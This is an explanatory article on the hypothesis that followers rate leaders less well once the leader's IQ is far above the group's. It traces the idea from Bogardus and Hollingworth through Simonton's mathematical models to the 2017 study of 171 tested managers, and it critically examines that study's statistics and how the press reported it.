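# The curvilinear relation between leader intelligence and perceived effectiveness

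## What the claim is and where it came from

The curvilinear relation between leader intelligence and perceived effectiveness is a hypothesis in the psychology of leadership. It holds that people think better of a leader the more intelligent that leader is, but only up to a point somewhat above the average of the group, and that past this point their opinion drops. The usual explanation is that followers cannot make sense of someone whose thinking runs far ahead of theirs. Versions of the idea have circulated since the 1920s. Dean Keith Simonton, an American psychologist who studies historical figures, turned it into a mathematical theory in 1985, and the first direct test of a precise version came more than thirty years later, from Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*

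### IQ scores and the shape of the curve

An IQ is a score on an intelligence test, scaled so that the population average is 100. The standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15 points on most current tests and 16 in some older work. IQ scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve with most people near the middle and fewer toward either end. On the 15-point scale, about 84% of people score below 115 (one SD above the average), about 98% below 130 (two SDs) and about 99.9% below 145 (three SDs).

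An inverted-U relation is one in which the outcome rises with a trait, peaks, and then falls. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that colleagues rate leaders from 1 to 5 and that the average rating follows this formula:

$$\text{rating} = 4 - \frac{(\text{IQ} - 120)^2}{900}$$

A leader with an IQ of 90 gets an effectiveness rating of 3.0, one with 105 gets 3.75, and one with 120 gets the maximum of 4.0. The rating then falls to 3.75 at 135 and 3.0 at 150, so leaders with IQs of 90 and 150 seem equally effective to their colleagues.

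The claim is unusual because it includes a downturn. Diminishing returns are common, but they only flatten a curve. To tell a plateau from a decline, a researcher needs a fair number of leaders beyond the peak, and such people are scarce. In the invented example, perceived effectiveness drops by a quarter of a point between IQs of 120 and 135, and only about one person in a hundred has an IQ above 135.

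In most versions of the claim, the peak also depends on the group. These versions use the intelligence gap, which is the difference between the leader's intelligence and the group's average. Someone with an IQ of 130 is far above average in a typical office but might be unremarkable in a physics department.

### What counts as a good leader

Perceived effectiveness is how good followers, peers, superiors or voters judge a leader to be. It differs from leadership emergence, which is psychologists' term for who becomes a leader, and from objective effectiveness, which is what the leader's group achieves, measured without asking for opinions of the leader. A company's choice of one candidate over others to manage a regional sales office is an example of emergence. A yearly questionnaire asking the staff, the other managers and the boss how well the manager leads measures perceived effectiveness.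 Comparing the office's sales with those of similar offices measures objective effectiveness. A manager who drops a popular product that was losing money may do badly on the questionnaire but well on the sales figures.

The claim is about perceived effectiveness. Antonakis and colleagues say so explicitly, but the qualification is easy to lose in retelling. In *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, written for the British Psychological Society, Fradera (2017) attributes the judgment to peers and subordinates in the full headline, but then refers in the opening paragraph to evidence that too much intelligence can harm leadership effectiveness, without that qualification. Ratings alone can't establish such harm. A leader whom nobody rates highly may well find it harder to get things done, but that is a further causal claim and needs its own evidence.

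Researchers have usually described the relation between intelligence and leadership as a straight line with a gentle upward slope. In a 2004 meta-analysis, the psychologists Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies found a corrected correlation of .27 between intelligence and leadership overall. The correlation between tested intelligence and perceived effectiveness was .17. At that correlation, a leader one SD above the average leader in intelligence can expect effectiveness ratings about 0.17 SD above average, which is a small difference.

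Antonakis and colleagues argue that such a figure may misrepresent the relation if the true shape is curved, and the invented example shows how. Five leaders spaced evenly from 90 to 150 on that curve produce a correlation of exactly zero. Without the two leaders above the peak, the correlation is .96. A weak positive correlation would appear if intelligence helped a little at every level, but it might also appear if intelligence helped a lot at first and then hurt. A weak correlation therefore doesn't rule out a peak, but it isn't evidence for one either.

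### Bogardus on distance

The earliest statement in this line of thought is *Leadership and Social Distance*, a 1927 essay by Emory Bogardus, a sociologist at the University of Southern California. He defined a leader as someone who surpasses others in some activity and whom they recognize as superior in it. He thought a person's standing depended at least as much on recognition as on achievement, so perception was part of the idea from the start. Surpassing others creates what he called vertical social distance. All leadership involves some of this distance, but he warned that a great deal of it "may remove possible leaders too far from possible followers."

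Bogardus thought the distance shrinks when members are loyal to the group or feel that the leader's success raises their own status. He also saw a danger in too little personal distance, because intimacy reduces prestige, but he made an exception for skills that anyone can see and values highly, such as surgery, aviation or football. He offered that exception as an answer to the problem of closeness and didn't say whether visible results also help a leader who is too far ahead to be understood. They might, since a patient can notice having recovered without understanding the operation.

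Bogardus's essay has no data. He did not report on a particular group or measure intelligence, and he used "achievement" to cover boxing as well as poetry. He concluded that researchers should start measuring the distances.

### Hollingworth's thirty points

The 30-point IQ gap that people still quote comes from Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist at Teachers College, Columbia University. She spent twenty-three years looking in and around New York City for children who scored 180 or higher on the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, and found twelve. *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet* (Hollingworth, 1942), published three years after her death, combines case histories of the twelve with several of her later papers. In one of those papers, she wrote that a child who leads other children must be "more intelligent, but not too much more intelligent" than they are. She said that leadership generally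 will not form, or will break up, once the gap exceeds about 30 IQ points.

Hollingworth introduced the rule with the words "Observation of children suggests." She did not say how many groups she had observed or explain why the limit should be 30 points rather than 20 or 45. She did describe individual children at length, often vividly. One seven-year-old boy with an IQ of 178 carried his favorite books to school to share with the third grade. The other children made fun of him, threw the books on the floor and pulled his hair. Of the six young children with IQs above 180 whom she knew by 1931, five had conspicuous trouble playing with others. One of them, a six-year-old with an IQ of 187, used words that his playmates did not know, and she concluded that they literally could not understand each other.

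These stories fit the comprehension explanation, but other factors were also involved. The same six-year-old kept trying to turn ordinary play into complicated games with distant goals, and Hollingworth wrote that his playmates resented his attempts to reform them. Children can resent that even when they understand what he wants. When he tried to play with twelve-year-olds, who were closer to his mental level, they turned him away for being a baby.

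Age is a serious confounder throughout. Schools often moved gifted children up several grades, so a child who was much more intelligent than the rest of the class was often also the youngest and smallest. Hollingworth wrote that a very young boy in high school was less likely to win elected posts because of his size, voice and childish clothes. She expected many of the social difficulties to fade once gifted people grew up and could choose their company. A shortage of leaders among such pupils may therefore be due as much to their size as to their IQ.

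Hollingworth reported one exception to her rule. An eleven-year-old with an IQ close to 180 ran for class president in a senior high school where his classmates were around sixteen. A rival's supporter told the class that it didn't want a president in knee pants. The boy pointed to the portrait of George Washington on the wall and said that Washington had been wearing knee pants when he became the father of the country. He won by a large majority. Hollingworth attributed the victory to his audacity, presence of mind, good humor and real wish to be a popular leader, which suggests that social skill can help someone lead despite a gap in intelligence that would otherwise be too wide. Zaccaro (2007), reviewing research on leaders' traits, notes that Moss had proposed in 1931 that cognitive ability could do little for a leader without social competence.

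The knee-pants case may be less of an exception than it looks, though, because Hollingworth's IQs were ratios. The level a child reached on the test was expressed as an age, divided by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 130 performed like an average thirteen-year-old. This boy, an eleven-year-old with an IQ of 180, performed like someone of nearly twenty, and he was addressing sixteen-year-olds. His IQ was surely much more than 30 points above the class average, but the difference in what he and his classmates could follow might have been modest.

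The ratio also means that 30 points on her scale can't be carried over to adults as a fixed quantity. It amounts to less than two years of mental development at age six and more than three and a half at age twelve. The spread of scores was also unsettled. Her book gives it in "probable errors," an older unit, which convert to an SD of about 12 points for the test's original 1916 sample and about 16 for the better sample behind the 1937 revision. Thirty points was thus between 1.8 and 2.5 SDs, depending on which sample one trusts.

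Elsewhere in the book Hollingworth proposed an "optimum intelligence" of roughly 125 to 155. Children in this range, she thought, were far enough above average to win the confidence of many of their fellows, which brought leadership, and common enough to find friends like themselves. She thought children above 170 were too intelligent for most of the people they met to understand. This range is hard to reconcile with the 30-point limit, which in a class that averages 100 falls at 130, close to the bottom of the range. The two ideas are compatible only if bright children mostly lead bright groups. Hollingworth did believe that neighborhoods and schools sorted children by ability, and she argued that the very brightest could develop as leaders only in special classes. So on her own account, whether a child's IQ was suited to leadership depended on the group's average.

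Later writers stretched the rule well beyond what she had said. In *The Myth of The 30 IQ Point "Communication Range"*, the pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic (2017) examined the popular belief that two people more than 30 IQ points apart cannot hold a meaningful conversation. Believers usually credit it to Hollingworth, but she never used the phrase "communication range." Neuroskeptic traced it to a 1987 article by Grady Towers in the journal of the Prometheus Society, a club for people who score above the 99.997th percentile. Towers, who was not a psychologist, had no data and inferred a limit on genuine communication between any two people from her sentence about which children lead other children.

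### Stogdill's review and the group average

The American psychologist Ralph Stogdill reviewed studies of leaders' traits in 1948, and Wren (1995) reprints an abridged version of the review in *The Leaders Companion*. At least fifteen of the studies supported the conclusion that the average person in a leadership position is more intelligent than the average member of the group. Much of the evidence came from young people, including school pupils and members of boys' gangs and play groups. Leaders in the gangs and play groups stood out for their athletic ability and physical prowess.

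Stogdill is better known for what he said about the limits of such findings. He wrote that a person does not become a leader by having some combination of traits; the leader's characteristics must bear a relevant relation to those of the followers. He counted the followers' "mental level" as part of the situation a leader faces. According to a later review by Zaccaro, Stogdill's survey indicated that the level of the average group member limited the influence of a leader's intelligence. This is close to the view of Bogardus and Hollingworth, but it draws on a wider body of research than either of them had. Most of what Stogdill summarized concerns who holds a position of leadership rather than how effective leaders are, although later writers often cited his conclusions as if they were about effectiveness.

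Comparisons between leaders and the average of their groups also have a base-rate problem. Suppose a researcher finds that leaders in school classes usually stand above the class average but seldom by 30 points or more. Leaders that far ahead would be rare even if every class followed its brightest member. With a 15-point SD, only about 2% of children are 30 points or more above average, so more than half of classes of 25 drawn at random from the population would contain no such child. To show that a large gap keeps a child from leading, a researcher would have to look at the classes that do have such a pupil and see how often the others pass over that pupil for someone less able.

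### Ghiselli's managers and Gibb's crowd

Edwin Ghiselli, an industrial psychologist, studied the question in adults at work. His 1963 report on managers is also available here only through Zaccaro, who says that Ghiselli found a curvilinear relation between intelligence and performance, with very high and very low scorers less effective than those in between. This is the closest of the early reports to the modern claim, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it because Zaccaro's summary does not include the number of managers or explain how Ghiselli measured performance. The result concerns perceived effectiveness if superiors rated the managers, but not if Ghiselli measured their output, in which case it would be more surprising.

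A bend in the scores can also arise by chance, particularly at the top end, where a few people may determine the shape of the line. Researchers usually check for this by adding the square of intelligence to the equation, which lets the fitted line bend, and testing whether it fits better than a straight line. Because a relation that only levels off will often pass this test, they also have to show that ratings fall among the leaders above the supposed peak. Neither Bogardus nor Hollingworth attempted any such test, and Zaccaro mentions none in Ghiselli's case.

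The best-known sentence on the subject is from the psychologist Cecil Gibb, who wrote in 1969 that a country is governed more wisely the more intelligent its rulers are, and added that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand." Antonakis and colleagues quote the sentence and call it cynical, but it is more careful than many later summaries because Gibb distinguished how well rulers govern from whether the crowd prefers them. He claimed that the quality of government keeps rising with the ruler's intelligence, without a peak, and that only the crowd's preference reverses. Gibb presented this as what the evidence suggested, but the quoted sentence gives no figures for either claim, and children choosing a class president are very different from citizens choosing a government.

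## Simonton's theory of why influence should peak

Gibb thought that the crowd turns away from rulers it cannot understand, but he did not explain why this should happen at one level of intelligence rather than another. Simonton offered an explanation in *Intelligence and Personal Influence in Groups*, published in *Psychological Review* in 1985. He calculated how intelligent the most influential member of a group should be from a few assumptions about who will listen to whom. *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton's list of summaries of his own publications, gives the result of each of the paper's four models. Antonakis and colleagues later restated the reasoning behind the models.

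The models predict influence over other members of the group, which isn't quite the same as perceived effectiveness. Antonakis and colleagues apply the predictions to ratings because, in their view, people accept someone as a leader when they see that person as the best at solving their problems. None of the formulas depends on whether the leader's solutions work, so they don't predict objective effectiveness.

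Each formula uses z, the number of SDs by which the leader's intelligence exceeds the group's average, and Φ(z), the share of the group that falls below that point. Simonton assumed that intelligence follows a normal distribution within the group, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. He used an SD of 16 points, so in a group that averages 100, z = 1 means an IQ of 116.

### Model 1: superiority

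In the first model, people accept influence from anyone more intelligent than they are, because more intelligent people are better at solving problems. A leader's influence is then simply the share of the group that is less intelligent than the leader:

$$I_1(z) = \Phi(z)$$

Each member the leader surpasses in intelligence counts once, whether the gap is one point or fifty. Raising the leader's IQ from 100 to 116 therefore adds another 34% of the group, from 116 to 132 another 14%, and from 132 to 148 only 2%. According to Simonton, extra intelligence makes a negligible difference beyond an IQ of about 120, at which the leader already surpasses 89% of the group.

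Model 1 alone does not produce an inverted U. Its curve flattens but never falls, because a leader who becomes more intelligent never loses followers. Under this model, a researcher who studied only leaders with IQs above 120 would find almost no relation between intelligence and influence, which could make high intelligence look useless. Antonakis and colleagues use this point against the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, who wrote in *Outliers* (2008) that IQ points beyond about 120 seem to bring no measurable advantage. They reply that extra points still matter at the top, but less.

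### Model 2: comprehension

The second model adds the condition that people must be able to understand the leader. Simonton thought intelligence makes this harder because more intelligent people propose more sophisticated solutions and use more complex language. In Scientific American's simpler version, people don't understand what a brilliant leader says, and the leader's solutions are more complicated to implement. Trouble with implementation could hurt the group's results as well as the leader's standing, but the model only includes the loss of influence.

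Antonakis and colleagues add that a very intelligent leader may seem too "cerebral" to be typical of the group. This mechanism is separate from difficulty understanding the leader, since people can understand everything someone says and still find them aloof and bookish.

Simonton set the limit of comprehension at one SD. A leader can then influence members who are less intelligent, but by no more than 16 points:

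$$I_2(z) = \Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1)$$

Members above the leader still don't count, because they can follow the leader but don't see the leader as superior. If the leader's intelligence rises slightly, the leader gains the people just overtaken, at z, and loses those who have just fallen out of range, at z − 1. The gain exceeds the loss as long as the bell curve is higher at z than at z − 1. Influence peaks when the two heights are equal, which happens when both points are equally far from the average, at z = 0.5, or an IQ of 108.

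This peak is low both in IQ and in the share of the group the leader reaches. About three people in ten have an IQ above 108, and a leader at 108 reaches only members with IQs between 92 and 108, who make up 38% of the group. At an IQ of 132, a leader reaches 14%.

### Model 3: criticism

A leader with an IQ of 108 has many intellectual superiors, and in Model 2 they do no harm. In the third model they do, because they can find fault with the leader's ideas or offer better ones. Simonton subtracted them from the followers who understand:

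$$I_3(z) = [\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1)] - [1 - \Phi(z)] = 2\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1) - 1$$

Overtaking someone now counts double, since it removes a critic and adds a follower. Losing someone at the bottom of the range still counts once. At the peak the two effects balance. With φ for the height of the bell curve, which is proportional to $e^{-z^2/2}$, this means:

$$2\varphi(z) = \varphi(z-1)$$

Taking logarithms gives:

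$$\ln 2 - \frac{z^2}{2} = -\frac{(z-1)^2}{2}$$

The squared terms cancel, which leaves:

$$z = \frac{1}{2} + \ln 2 \approx 1.19$$

In a group that averages 100, this is an IQ of 119. The table follows a leader up the scale.

| Leader's distance above average (z) | IQ (SD of 16) | Share who accept and understand | Share able to criticize | Net influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
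| 0.5 | 108 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 1.19 | 119 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 132 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 148 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

A negative score means that critics outnumber followers. As the leader's IQ rises from 108 to 119, the leader loses some followers but loses critics much faster, so the peak is higher than in Model 2. Above 119, few critics remain.

The top of the curve is quite flat. Net influence is 0.18 at an IQ of 116 and 0.17 at 124, against a maximum of 0.19, so a leader who misses the optimum by a few points loses almost no influence. The curve also falls more slowly than it rises. Net influence is −0.06 one SD below the peak and 0.09 one SD above it. Testing the theory with a squared term means fitting a parabola, which is symmetrical and falls without limit, so it might fit well around the peak and still exaggerate how badly leaders do at an IQ of 150.

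For a leader far more intelligent than everyone else, Simonton's curve levels off just above zero, because the share of the group who can understand the leader and the share who can criticize the leader both shrink toward nothing. A person with an IQ of about 105 scores zero, and a person of exactly average intelligence scores below zero. Taken literally, the model gives an isolated genius slightly more influence than the typical member of the group. It has no term for resentment, which some of the children Hollingworth described clearly faced.

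### Model 4: groups with different averages

The first three models measure the leader against a single population. Groups differ in average intelligence, however, and Antonakis and colleagues mention juvenile gangs and national parliaments as contrasting cases. The University of Lausanne's *The leadership IQ dilemma* explains that the average intelligence of co-workers varies with the kind of work, and that the best level for the leader rises with that average. Model 4 applies Model 3 to each group separately and measures z from that group's mean.

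In a group with an average IQ of 110, a leader's influence should peak at an IQ of about 129. Someone with an IQ of 145 would be far past the peak in a group that averages 100 but very close to it in one that averages 126. No IQ is too high for leadership in itself. Antonakis and colleagues give the example of Sheldon Cooper, the physicist in the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, who could lead if he found bright enough followers.

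Model 4 also implies that, across groups, the IQ of the most influential member should correlate highly with the group's average. Simonton expected a gap of 8 to 20 points between the two, depending on the version of the model. This prediction is easier to satisfy than it looks, especially in small groups. The smartest of five people drawn at random is, on average, 1.16 SDs above the population mean, which is almost exactly the optimum in Model 3. A group of that size will therefore usually end up with the same leader whether it follows the person closest to the optimum or simply the smartest person.

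Applying the model to real managers requires the average IQ of the people they lead. Antonakis and colleagues had not tested the subordinates of the middle managers they studied, so they used the test publisher's figures for clerks and general office workers, whose average IQ was about 106. With an SD of 15, 1.2 SDs is 18 points, so the predicted peak is 106 + 18 = 124. The publisher's averages for these jobs range from 104 to 108, so the prediction could as easily have been 122 or 126.

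### Task goals and social goals

In Simonton's theory, the peak also depends on how much the group values task goals, such as finishing a project or winning a contract, relative to social and emotional goals, such as morale and mutual support. Antonakis and colleagues say that when social goals dominate, Model 2 is most useful and the best leader is only half an SD above the group. For the office workers, this would be an IQ of about 114 (they give 115). The figure of 124 applies when the two kinds of goal have roughly equal weight. When the goals are almost entirely about the task, Antonakis and colleagues use Model 1, which has no peak. They expect chief executives to be closer to this case than middle managers are.

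One way to see how the balance works is to let critics count λ times as much as followers, instead of equally. This is an extension worked out here, not part of Simonton's summary. The peak is then at:

$$z = \frac{1}{2} + \ln(1 + \lambda)$$

The formula gives Model 2 when λ = 0 and Model 3 when λ = 1. In a group with an average IQ of 100, the peak is at about 115 if critics count half as much as followers and about 126 if they count twice as much. Model 3's equal weights are therefore a convenient choice, and other weights can move the peak by several points. Simonton's formula also treats everyone brighter than the leader as a critic, although a brighter deputy may be a leader's most useful ally. If many of these people are allies, λ is smaller and the peak is lower.

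Because of the logarithm, fear of criticism alone raises the peak only slowly and never removes it. Critics would have to count about eleven times as much as followers to move the peak to three SDs above the average. The peak disappears only if followers no longer need to understand the leader. So when Antonakis and colleagues say that Model 1 fits task-oriented leadership, they must be assuming that people judge such leaders mainly by results. That is plausible for a chief executive, who can be judged by the share price, but less so for a project manager, whose team has to understand the plan to carry it out.

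This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute. A peak anywhere from half an SD to 1.2 SDs above the group mean fits some mixture of task and social goals, and a curve with no peak fits a sufficiently task-oriented group. When the observed peak was near an IQ of 120, Antonakis and colleagues suggested that their managers leaned somewhat toward social goals. They may be right, but a strict test would measure the balance of goals first and use it to predict the peak.

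### How much depends on the one-SD limit

Antonakis and colleagues restate the one-SD limit without citing any measurement of how much listeners understand at different IQ gaps from a speaker. Read literally, the limit means that someone with an IQ of 132 on Simonton's scale, which about one person in 44 exceeds, could be understood only by people above 116, who are about one in six. That seems far too strict for ordinary conversation, but it is more believable as a limit on following a complicated argument well enough to be persuaded by it. The popular 30-point limit is about twice as wide and has no better support.

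Suppose the comprehension range is w SDs instead of one. Repeating the derivation of Model 3 gives a more general peak, which is again a consequence worked out here and not a result from the 1985 paper:

$$z = \frac{w}{2} + \frac{\ln 2}{w}$$

| Comprehension range (w, in SDs) | Peak (SDs above average) | Peak IQ (SD of 16) | Net influence at the peak | Net influence at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
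| 0.5 | 1.64 | 126 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 119 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 1.21 | 119 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 122 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 128 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The location of the peak hardly depends on the range. It is always at least 1.18 SDs above the average, whatever w is, and for any range between 0.75 and 2 SDs it falls between IQs of 119 and 122. With equal weights, Hollingworth's 30 points and Simonton's 16 lead to nearly the same optimum. Simonton's prediction therefore holds even if his guess about comprehension was wrong by a factor of two. But for the same reason, we can learn very little from a peak in the right place about how far apart in intelligence two people can be and still understand each other.

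The comprehension range affects how much influence a leader loses beyond the peak. A leader at z = 3 has about a tenth of the influence of a leader at the peak if the range is one SD, and more than half if it is three SDs. To estimate the range from ratings, a researcher would need enough leaders at the far right of the curve to see how steeply it falls.

In Simonton's formula, a member 15 points below the leader understands completely and a member 17 points below understands nothing. This sharp cutoff can't be right, but it has little effect on where the peak falls. If comprehension instead falls linearly, from complete at the leader's own level to none at two SDs below, the peak moves from 1.19 to about 1.33 SDs above the mean, or from an IQ of 119 to 121.

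The spread of the group makes a bigger difference. Antonakis and colleagues added 18 points to the office workers' average, which is correct if office workers vary as much as the whole population. People in similar jobs probably vary less, because hiring and schooling have already sorted them. If the group's SD were 10 points, with the same average and a comprehension limit still at 15 points, the limit would equal 1.5 of the group's SDs. The peak would then be about 1.21 SDs, or 12 points, above the average, and the predicted optimum would drop from 124 to 118.

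### Following without understanding

All the models with a peak assume that a member who cannot understand the leader contributes nothing to the leader's influence. But people often follow advice they don't understand, because they have seen the results (as with Bogardus's surgeons and aviators) or trust someone who vouches for the expert.

The effect of such deference is easy to calculate. Suppose that a fraction t of the members who are too far below to follow the leader accept the leader anyway. Model 3 becomes:

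$$I(z) = 2\Phi(z) - (1-t)\,\Phi(z-1) - 1$$

If t is one half, the peak moves up to an IQ of about 130 and, more importantly, the decline almost disappears. Net influence is 0.53 at the peak and approaches 0.50 for a leader infinitely far above the group, a difference too small to detect in any survey of managers. If t is zero, as in Simonton's version, net influence falls from 0.19 to zero. A detectable downturn therefore occurs only if most of the people who cannot follow the leader's thinking withhold their support for that reason.

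This seems more likely in some settings than in others. When a leader's decisions produce quick, visible results, followers can judge the leader by those results as well as by the reasoning. In a large company, a manager's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, so colleagues filling in a questionnaire have to judge mostly by what the manager says and does from day to day.

### Leaders who simplify

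Simonton's theory contains an exception that could eliminate the inverted U. Models 2 to 4 assume that a leader's speech reflects their intelligence, so that a leader with an IQ of 140 also talks at that level. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if very intelligent leaders make their message simple enough for everyone, and both the less and the more intelligent members still accept it, comprehension no longer matters and Model 1 becomes the better description.

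Adding critics does not bring the peak back. If everyone less intelligent than the leader understands, Model 3 reduces to:

$$\Phi(z) - [1 - \Phi(z)] = 2\Phi(z) - 1$$

This is the Model 1 curve stretched to run from −1 to 1, and it never falls. A leader who simplifies only partly still benefits. Speaking one SD below their own level in effect widens the comprehension range from one SD to two, which at z = 2 raises net influence from 0.11 to 0.45.

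In Simonton's theory, highly intelligent leaders will not simplify their language for two reasons. Less intelligent listeners may find it condescending, and peers and more intelligent listeners may think the speaker is unsophisticated. These reasons concern the audience's reaction and do not imply that a highly intelligent person is unable to speak plainly.

The worry about seeming unsophisticated to more intelligent people should weaken as the leader's own intelligence rises. Only 2% of the group is more intelligent than a leader at z = 2, and about one person in 740 is at z = 3 or above. The leaders who most need to simplify therefore have the fewest such people to disappoint. Peers are a better reason for caution, since a manager's standing may depend on a handful of colleagues who are nearly as bright. But a manager can often give those colleagues the technical version in a separate meeting.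 This is much harder with a mixed audience, such as a whole company listening to one speech.

Simplifying can sound condescending, but that depends on listeners noticing that the speaker is holding something back. A clear explanation doesn't have to sound that way, and listeners who have never heard the complicated version have little to compare it with.

A more serious difficulty is that some ideas may be too complex to simplify. A leader can always state a conclusion in plain words ("we should close the Leeds office"), but the argument for it may depend on several interacting facts that many listeners cannot keep in mind at once. They then understand what the leader wants but cannot check the reasoning, so they have to decide whether to trust the leader's judgment. Simplification then helps only to the extent that they are willing to defer.

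Researchers could test Simonton's two reasons directly by having listeners rate a speaker who gives either a plain or a complex version of the same proposal. If listeners at every level of intelligence rate the plain speaker at least as highly as the complex one, neither reason gives leaders grounds to avoid simplifying.

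## The 2017 field study of managers and their colleagues' ratings

To test Simonton's prediction, Antonakis and colleagues collected intelligence scores over six years from mid-level managers attending leadership workshops, along with ratings of the managers by people who worked with them. Of the 379 managers, 351 came from seven multinational companies and 28 from an executive education course. The sample covered 30 countries, but more than a third of the managers were in Switzerland, and almost two-thirds worked in insurance or food manufacturing.

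The companies' human resources offices supplied the raters so that managers could not nominate their friends. The aim was for six to eight subordinates, three or four peers, and the boss to rate each manager. A total of 2,905 colleagues, between seven and eight per manager on average, filled in an online questionnaire anonymously.

### The 171 managers with test scores

Managers took the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a 12-minute intelligence test, in English and under supervision. Doubling a Wonderlic score and adding 60 gives an approximate IQ. The average score was 25.3, or an IQ of about 111, with a standard deviation of 6.2 (about 12 IQ points). Scores ranged from 11 to 43, or IQs of 82 to 146.

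More than half of the 379 managers never took the intelligence test. Antonakis and colleagues had sixteen opportunities to collect data but could fit the test into only eight. Their main results come from the 171 managers with complete data, who were from four companies and 25 countries. Press accounts usually give only the figure of 379. Fradera writes that all 379 completed the test, and Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* describes 379 leaders who took IQ tests.

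The untested managers were probably not unusual. Their personality, age and sex did not differ detectably from those of the tested managers (p = .83), as one would expect if scheduling decided who took the test. Antonakis and colleagues also analyzed all 379 managers with a method that uses whatever data are available for each one. The 208 untested managers help to estimate how age or personality relates to ratings, but because their IQ scores are missing, they add almost no information about how ratings change at high IQs.

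Another weakness is that the test was in English. Only 51 of the 379 managers were in the UK, Ireland or the United States, so most of them probably took a timed test in a second language. Some of the low scores may reflect slow reading in English.

### What the colleagues rated

On the questionnaire, colleagues judged how much the manager showed each of thirteen leadership styles. People associate ten of these styles with good leaders. Five are "transformational" (such as inspiring others or encouraging new ideas), four are "instrumental" (such as setting strategy or clearing obstacles from subordinates' work), and the tenth is rewarding people for meeting agreed goals. The other three have a bad reputation: watching for mistakes, stepping in only after something has gone wrong, and avoiding leadership altogether.

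None of these is quite the same as perceived effectiveness. At a reviewer's suggestion, Antonakis and colleagues added two scales that come closer, one for satisfaction with the leader and one for the leader's effectiveness. Even the effectiveness scale records only opinions. Harris (2017) nevertheless wrote on the World Economic Forum's website, in *Being too intelligent can make you a less effective leader*, that the brightest people are "actually less effective leaders."

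Colleagues often rated the same manager differently, and differences between managers accounted for only about 16% of the variation in individual ratings. Averaging over seven or eight raters raises the reliability to about .58, which still leaves a lot of noise. Noise makes real curvature harder to detect, but in a small sample it also tends to exaggerate any curvature that researchers do detect.

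### How a regression gives a peak

Antonakis and colleagues fitted a quadratic regression for each style. In simplified form, it is:

$$\text{rating} = a + b_1x + b_2x^2 + \text{controls}$$

Here x is the manager's test score, in SDs above or below the average manager. If b₂ is zero, the relation is a straight line. If b₂ is negative, it is a parabola that opens downward. The slope at any score is b₁ + 2b₂x, and the peak is where the slope is zero:

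$$x_{\text{peak}} = -\frac{b_1}{2b_2}$$

With invented coefficients of b₁ = 0.30 and b₂ = −0.20, the peak is 0.75 SDs above the average manager. That is a Wonderlic score of 30, or an IQ of 120.

The controls were sex, age, five personality traits from a 240-item questionnaire, and separate variables for each company, country and year. These separate variables remove average differences between groups, such as any tendency for Dutch managers to get higher ratings than Greek ones. They also mean that a manager who is the only one from a country contributes nothing to the estimated curve, which is a drawback in a sample spread over 25 countries. Antonakis and colleagues also corrected for measurement error, assuming a reliability of .85 for the test score and .72 for its square.

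### The bend and the peak

The squared term was negative for all ten favorable styles and significant for eight of them, seven at the 5% level and one at the 10% level. An asterisk in the table marks significance at the 5% level. Slopes are in standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of intelligence.

| Favorable style | Squared term | Peak IQ | Slope at a Wonderlic score of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
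| Colleagues' trust and admiration | −.39* | 119 | −.82* |
| Acting on shared values | −.25* | 121 | −.48 |
| Inspiring motivation | −.23 | 121 | −.43 |
| Encouraging new ideas | −.25* | 122 | −.45 |
| Attention to individuals | −.31* | 121 | −.59 |
| Monitoring the business environment | −.36* | 118 | −.82* |
| Forming and carrying out strategy | −.31* | 121 | −.58 |
| Clearing subordinates' path to goals | −.32* | 117 | −.75* |
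| Rewarding agreed performance | −.19 | no significant bend | |
| Monitoring outcomes | −.17 | no significant bend | |

The average peak was at a Wonderlic score of 30, or an IQ of 120, compared with Simonton's prediction of 124. The eight slopes at the predicted peak did not jointly differ significantly from zero (p = .63), and Antonakis and colleagues concluded that the discrepancy was within sampling error. However, the average slope at that point was −.37 and narrowly missed significance at the 5% level, so ratings may already have been falling at 124. The data are compatible with Simonton's figure, but because the sample was so small, they are also compatible with a fairly wide range of other peaks.

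Adding the squared term for intelligence raised the explained variance by about 3.4 percentage points, averaged over the thirteen styles. The linear term added only half a point. Testing only for a linear relation would have revealed little, since the simple correlations between test scores and the ten favorable styles ranged from .04 to .18.

Ratings rose steeply with intelligence at the lower end of the range. The average slope was .55 at a Wonderlic score of 23 (IQ 106), .33 at the managers' mean, and −.61 at a score of 35. Antonakis and colleagues equate 35 with an IQ of 128, although their conversion formula gives 130. They also give the slope at 35 as −.37 at one point, but their table of slopes lists that value for a score of 32.5.

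The published slopes are also inconsistent with a peak at a score of 30, which affects how steep the decline looks. A parabola's slope changes by the same amount with each additional point, and the four average slopes do lie on a straight line, but that line crosses zero at a score of about 28.7, an IQ of 117. The same kind of gap appears for each of the eight styles. The software may have rescaled the squared score separately, in which case that term's coefficient can't be used directly in the slope formula. If the peak is at 30 and the slope at the mean is .33, the slope at 35 should be about −.34, a little over half the published figure.

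Few managers scored in this region. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 38 of the 171 scored above 30, about 21 above the predicted peak of 32.5, and about 10 above 35. Averaged over the eight styles, the association with less effective leadership beyond an IQ of 128 was clear and statistically significant, as Fradera says, but only three of the eight slopes were significant at 5%. On the effectiveness scale, the closest to the original claim, the curvature was significant and the peak was at an IQ of 119, but the slope at a score of 35 was −.54 and significant only at 10%.

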